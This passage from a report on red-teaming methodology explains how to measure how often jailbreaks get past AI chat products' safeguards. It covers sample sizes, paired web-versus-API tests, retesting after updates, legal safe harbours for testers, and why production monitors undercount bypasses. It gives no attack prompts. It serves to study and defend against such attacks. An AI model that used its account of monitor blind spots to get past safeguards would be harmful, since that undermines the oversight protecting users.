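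The estimates for each class are much less precise. Class B did worst in the test, but the three intervals overlap so much that the true order could be different. Four times as many requests would roughly halve the width of the intervals. For example, 24 bypasses in 240 requests would give an overall interval of 7% to 14%.

The requests must be distinct because repeats add less information. Suppose the team had instead sent 12 requests five times each, and results for the same request had a correlation of 0.5. The 60 attempts would give about as much information as 20 independent ones, and an observed rate of 10% would have an interval of roughly 3% to 30%.

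False positives matter a lot at a rate this low. If the six bypasses had been found by an automated judge that catches 95% of real bypasses but wrongly accepts 5% of failures, the corrected rate would be only 5.6%. With a false positive rate of 10%, all six could be failures that the judge wrongly accepted. Sixty answers are few enough for two people to read every one, including those that look like refusals.

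If the team found no bypasses, the bypass rate could still be well above zero. At a true rate of 3%, 100 independent requests would produce no bypasses about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). In general, zero successes in *n* independent requests rules out rates above about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 requests without a bypass.

### Comparing the web product with the API

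Sending the same 60 requests through the API as well lets the team estimate the gap between the routes. Suppose 15 of them succeed there:

| | Bypass on the web | No bypass on the web |
|---|---|---|
| **Bypass through the API** | 4 | 11 |
| **No bypass through the API** | 2 | 43 |

The bypass rate is 25% through the API and 10% in the web product, a gap of 15 percentage points. Of the 60 requests, 47 had the same result on both routes, so they affect the gap only by counting toward the total. The evidence about which route is easier to bypass comes entirely from the other 13. Of these, 11 succeeded only through the API and 2 only in the web product, so the gap is (11 − 2)/60.

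The sign test used earlier for the sensitive statements (the exact form of McNemar's test) gives a *p*-value of about 0.02 for a split of 11 to 2. An approximate 95% interval for the gap is 4 to 26 points.

This test can't be run on a study that publishes only the two totals. With 15 bypasses through the API and 6 on the web, the split would be 9 to 0 (*p* = 0.004) if all six web bypasses had also succeeded through the API, and 15 to 6 (*p* = 0.08) if none had.

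At least six requests must have different results on the two routes, all in the same direction, before this test can give a *p*-value below 0.05. In the study by Lipphardt and colleagues, the human judges found only four such differences for ChatGPT, so even a 4 to 0 split would give a *p*-value of 0.125.

To plan a study, the team has to guess how often the web and API results will differ and how often the API will be the easier one to bypass when they do. If the API is easier to bypass in three quarters of the differing pairs, the study needs about 30 such pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. That means testing 150 requests if the results differ on 20% of them, or 600 if they differ on 5%. At Wang and colleagues' pace, sending 600 single messages on the web would take 12 hours, and 600 attacks of 20 turns each would take 240 hours.

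Some pairs will differ because of random variation within each route, which Encarnación and colleagues measured by repeating every prompt. But with a fixed number of queries, the team will usually learn more about the average gap by testing new requests than by repeating old ones.

### Testing again after an update

When the provider updates the product, the team needs to test again. Repeating the same requests makes the before-and-after comparison paired too, with the same advantage.

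But a fixed set gradually becomes a poor guide to new attacks. If the team reports its six bypasses and the provider fixes exactly those, the bypass rate on the old set will fall from 10% to zero, even if new requests from the same classes still succeed 10% of the time. The team should therefore add new requests at each round and report results for the old and new requests separately.

The jailbreak results in OpenAI's system card have a related bias. OpenAI generated its fixed set of jailbreaks with attacker models told to get past earlier GPT models. It says the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol on this set are therefore expected. The improvement from those models to Astra thus probably looks larger than it would with attacks chosen independently of any model. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from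 an attacker it had not used to produce training data.

### Permission and access

The terms of use described earlier prohibit most of this procedure unless the provider agrees to it. There are also practical barriers. When Lipphardt and colleagues tried to send queries with a script, they received a message about protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic. It is practical to type 60 requests by hand, but not 600 attacks of 20 turns each. Wang and colleagues have published their software for operating chat pages and advise users to follow the applicable terms, so automating the queries is now easier than getting permission.

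Researchers who look for ordinary software flaws have more protection. CyberScoop reports that in 2022 the US Department of Justice announced it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. Many companies also promise not to sue such researchers, a commitment known as a safe harbour. Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven leading AI developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research, according to a summary by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. The safe harbour Longpre and colleagues proposed would require researchers to protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business.

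HackerOne (2026), a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced a safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, and grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms. The safe harbour explicitly covers attempts to bypass safety measures. But according to HackerOne's documentation, adopting it doesn't change which systems a programme allows people to test, so a company could adopt it and still not allow testing of its chat product. HackerOne lists Anthropic among its customers, but doesn't say in its announcement which customers have adopted the safe harbour.

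*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes safe harbours that protect researchers from account suspension as well as lawsuits. Even if a developer has promised not to sue, suspending a tester's account can end a test before the sample is complete. Researchers would have to follow disclosed rules of engagement and could lose the protection if they broke them. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract now, without legislation.

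Invited evaluators have permission to test a model but often have too little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed to five business days of testing Astra before its release but got four, according to NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 are often necessary. Tests before release also can't measure how the finished product behaves after updates.

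In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document containing a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluation for large developers but does not require it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. California still has to decide how detailed the companies' published frameworks must be, which may affect how much outsiders learn about bypass rates.

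### Results with safeguards on and off

Until outside testers have better access, much of the evidence about current products will come from developers' own reports, where the safeguards can differ from one test to the next. OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests on the main model without its production safeguards, which it says make jailbreaks much harder. It also left those safeguards out of its tests of difficult conversations. The tests for users under 18 did include the protections for that age group, and some tests on self-harm and violence also included the system that carries safety signals between conversations.

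For cyber capabilities, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports results with a special level of access called Daybreak Blue, which it states is not the default production configuration. Combining figures from these documents into a single profile would mix results from several different systems.

OpenAI built its set of difficult conversations from cases that its existing models handled badly, so a tenfold improvement on that set would not mean a tenfold drop in bypasses among ordinary users.

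Better reporting would solve part of this problem. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard that covers what developers' evaluations test, how developers run them and how the results affect decisions. It starts with chemical and biological benchmarks. For jailbreaks, the most useful addition would be results for the same attempts with safeguards on and off, so that readers don't mistakenly multiply two separately measured rates.

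### Which claims each result supports

| Evidence | What it can establish | What a claim about the web product's bypass rate still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bare-model result | How often the model gives disallowed content under this attack without added filters | Filter results for the same attempts, and a test on the web |
| Guarded API result | The bypass rate for this API configuration | A paired sample on the web |
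| Live web result | The bypass rate for the sampled requests, account type and dates | Real users' mix of requests and number of retries |
| Production monitoring | How many bypasses the provider's detectors found in real traffic | The number of bypasses the detectors missed |

Results from a model tested without filters can still be useful for assessing a product built on it. If the model refuses every version of an attack, that attack is unlikely to be the product's main weakness, though the web product's instructions or a fallback model could change that.

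Production monitoring is the only one of the four that uses real requests in their real proportions, and OpenAI says it monitors its safety categories after launch. But the counts depend on the detector. If it finds 40 delivered bypasses per million conversations, the true number is 80 if it catches half of all bypasses and 400 if it catches a tenth. If the provider counts bypasses with the same classifier and threshold it uses to block answers, the count will be zero however many get through, because every answer the classifier flags has already been blocked.

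To estimate the misses, the provider needs people to review conversations that the detector did not flag. Random sampling is inefficient because, at 80 bypasses per million conversations, a random sample of 10,000 would contain none about 45% of the time. Reviewers could instead read more of the conversations that the classifier scored as borderline and weight the results to match overall traffic. They would find more bypasses for the same effort, but the estimate would still be uncertain for jailbreaks that the classifier scores as clearly harmless.
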